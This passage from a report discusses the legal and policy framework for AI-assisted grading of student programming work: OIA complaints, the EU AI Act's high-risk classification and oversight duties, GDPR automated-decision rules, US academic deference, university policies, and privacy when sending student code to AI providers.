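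The OIA doesn't appear to have published a decision on a case where a model is known to have proposed the mark. The closest case is in its *AI and academic misconduct* (2025). An MBA student complained that the feedback on a dissertation was too generic, and said a detection tool showed that AI had written part of the feedback. The university denied using AI. The OIA found it reasonable to rely more on the marker's account than on the detector, treated the quality of the feedback as academic judgment, and rejected the complaint.

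How a programming student frames a complaint could therefore matter. A complaint that the program's design deserved more points is about academic judgment, at least if a qualified person assessed the design, while a complaint that nobody ran the program, or that one assistant approved 80 grades in ten minutes, is about facts and procedure.

The OIA is now revising its rules. Dickinson reports in *Students lose procedural rights in the OIA's drive for simplicity* that the draft describes academic judgment as a decision only someone with the appropriate expertise can make. The draft would also cut the time limit for complaints from twelve months to six. The consultation has closed, and the law firm Pinsent Masons expects the new rules to take effect in autumn 2027. Many students may never use them, since only 8% of those in a survey Dickinson cites had heard of the OIA.

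### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their purpose and puts the strictest duties, short of a ban, on those it classes as high-risk. According to *AI in Education* (Limante, 2026), these include systems "intended to be used to evaluate learning outcomes" at any level of education. The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* gives examples. A system that evaluates assignments counting toward a final grade is high-risk, even if it only proposes grades. A learning assistant is also high-risk if teachers use its progress reports when they decide grades. A language app that students choose to use for their own practice, without gaining a credential, is not high-risk.

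The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that, under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, human involvement such as approving grades doesn't change a system's classification, because it doesn't change what the system is for. The guidelines are only an interpretation of the Act, and the EU's courts have the last word on what it means.

However, the Commission also describes a tool that looks for anomalies in grades teachers have already decided and passes them to a person to investigate. Such a tool can qualify for an exemption from the high-risk duties. A course in which staff grade first and a model then checks for inconsistencies might therefore be exempt, but it would not be if the same model proposed the grades. The exemption never applies to systems that profile individuals.

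For a high-risk system, the Act divides responsibility between the provider, usually the company that supplies it, and the deployer, here the university. Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically. Under Article 26, the university must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and tell students that it is using the system. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them.

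A university can also become a provider without building anything. Biranchi Poudyal's *University AI updates need renewed academic approval*, in Internet Policy Review, describes how Article 25 makes an organization a provider if it changes a system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. A department that starts grading with a general chatbot could be in that position. In Poudyal's example, a university approves a tool for feedback, and an update later lets the tool propose grades. Poudyal argues that such a change should require new academic approval, even if a lecturer still has to click "Confirm."

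These high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amendment adopted that year postponed them to December 2, 2027. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards, most of which are still being developed. Other parts of the Act already apply, including a ban on most systems that infer students' emotions.

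### Decisions without a person

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, has applied since 2018 and limits some automated grading. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Failing a module required for a degree would probably count, while losing two points on a weekly exercise probably wouldn't. The law allows exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that national law authorizes. Where a university relies on a contract or consent, the student can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

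A person's involvement can affect whether this rule applies, unlike the AI Act's classification, but only if that person has real influence over the result. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision if lenders drew strongly on it. The same reasoning might apply to suggested grades that staff almost always approve, although the case did not concern education. Britain loosened its own version of the rule in 2025 but kept the right to human intervention.

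The United States has no federal equivalent of the EU's high-risk category for grading systems, and its courts rarely interfere with academic decisions. In *Regents of the University of Michigan v. Ewing* (1985), a case about a student's dismissal, the Supreme Court said that judges should respect the faculty's professional judgment. They may override a decision only if it departs so far from academic norms as to show that those responsible "did not actually exercise professional judgment." A student whose grade came from an unchecked model could argue that nobody exercised professional judgment, much as Dickinson argues about Britain. FERPA, a federal privacy law, lets students inspect their records and have errors corrected, but not dispute whether they deserved a grade.

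### University policies

Many disputes will depend on a university's own rules, which vary widely. The London School of Economics (LSE) adopted Gordon and Walker's principles for a pilot year in 2025/26. Staff may use approved AI tools for feedback and rubrics, but they must decide the marks themselves, normally after reading the work. The policy forbids marking with little or no human involvement, except for multiple-choice tests and similar formats that computers already marked before generative AI. That exception might cover a conventional autograder, but it wouldn't cover a language model.

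Under LSE's policy, staff must tell students when and how they use AI in marking, and the university won't accept challenges to academic judgment where staff have used AI-assisted feedback appropriately. This protects the university in internal appeals, but it doesn't stop the Office of the Independent Adjudicator from asking whether an academic made the judgment.

Two Australian universities have different rules on using AI in grading, according to the *Internet Policy Review* article. The University of Melbourne lets staff use AI to help evaluate students' work if they review its output and remain responsible for the judgment. The University of Sydney prohibits AI-driven marks in summative assessment but permits approved tools for formative assessment and feedback.

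At Imperial College London, Daka found strict rules on students' use of AI but apparently no firm guidance on how much lecturers may use it for assessment. This leaves each department to decide what to tell students, and a student taking modules in two departments may not know which grades involved a model.

### Sending student code to outside companies

Most model graders run on a private company's computers, so using one means sending students' work outside the university. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that exam answers and an examiner's comments on them can be personal data. By the same reasoning, a student's program and a model's comments on it probably are too. Students could then use their right of access to request the comments, which would help with an appeal.

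Code can identify its author in less obvious ways than an essay can. It may contain a name in a comment at the top, a username in a file path, or an email address in the version history. Some students leave passwords or access keys in their programs. Abualkishik and colleagues removed names and student numbers before grading and used a business service under which OpenAI didn't store or reuse the data. Removing names reduces the risk but doesn't make the work anonymous, because the university can still match each program to a student.

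LSE forbids staff to upload student work to AI tools without explicit permission. In one of its examples, the lecturer instead writes an anonymous summary of how far each student met the criteria, and the model turns it into feedback. This protects privacy, but it means the model can't check the student's code.

Students who are asked for permission may feel unable to refuse the person who grades them, so a course that relies on consent should offer human grading on equal terms. Another option is to run a model on the university's own machines, as Lewis and Chen did at CUNY, although a model small enough for that may be less accurate.

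A company that deletes everything after grading protects students' privacy, but it can't later supply the output that a student wants to challenge. The university should therefore keep its own record of the prompt, output and model version, restrict who can see it, and delete it once the deadlines for appeals and outside complaints have passed.
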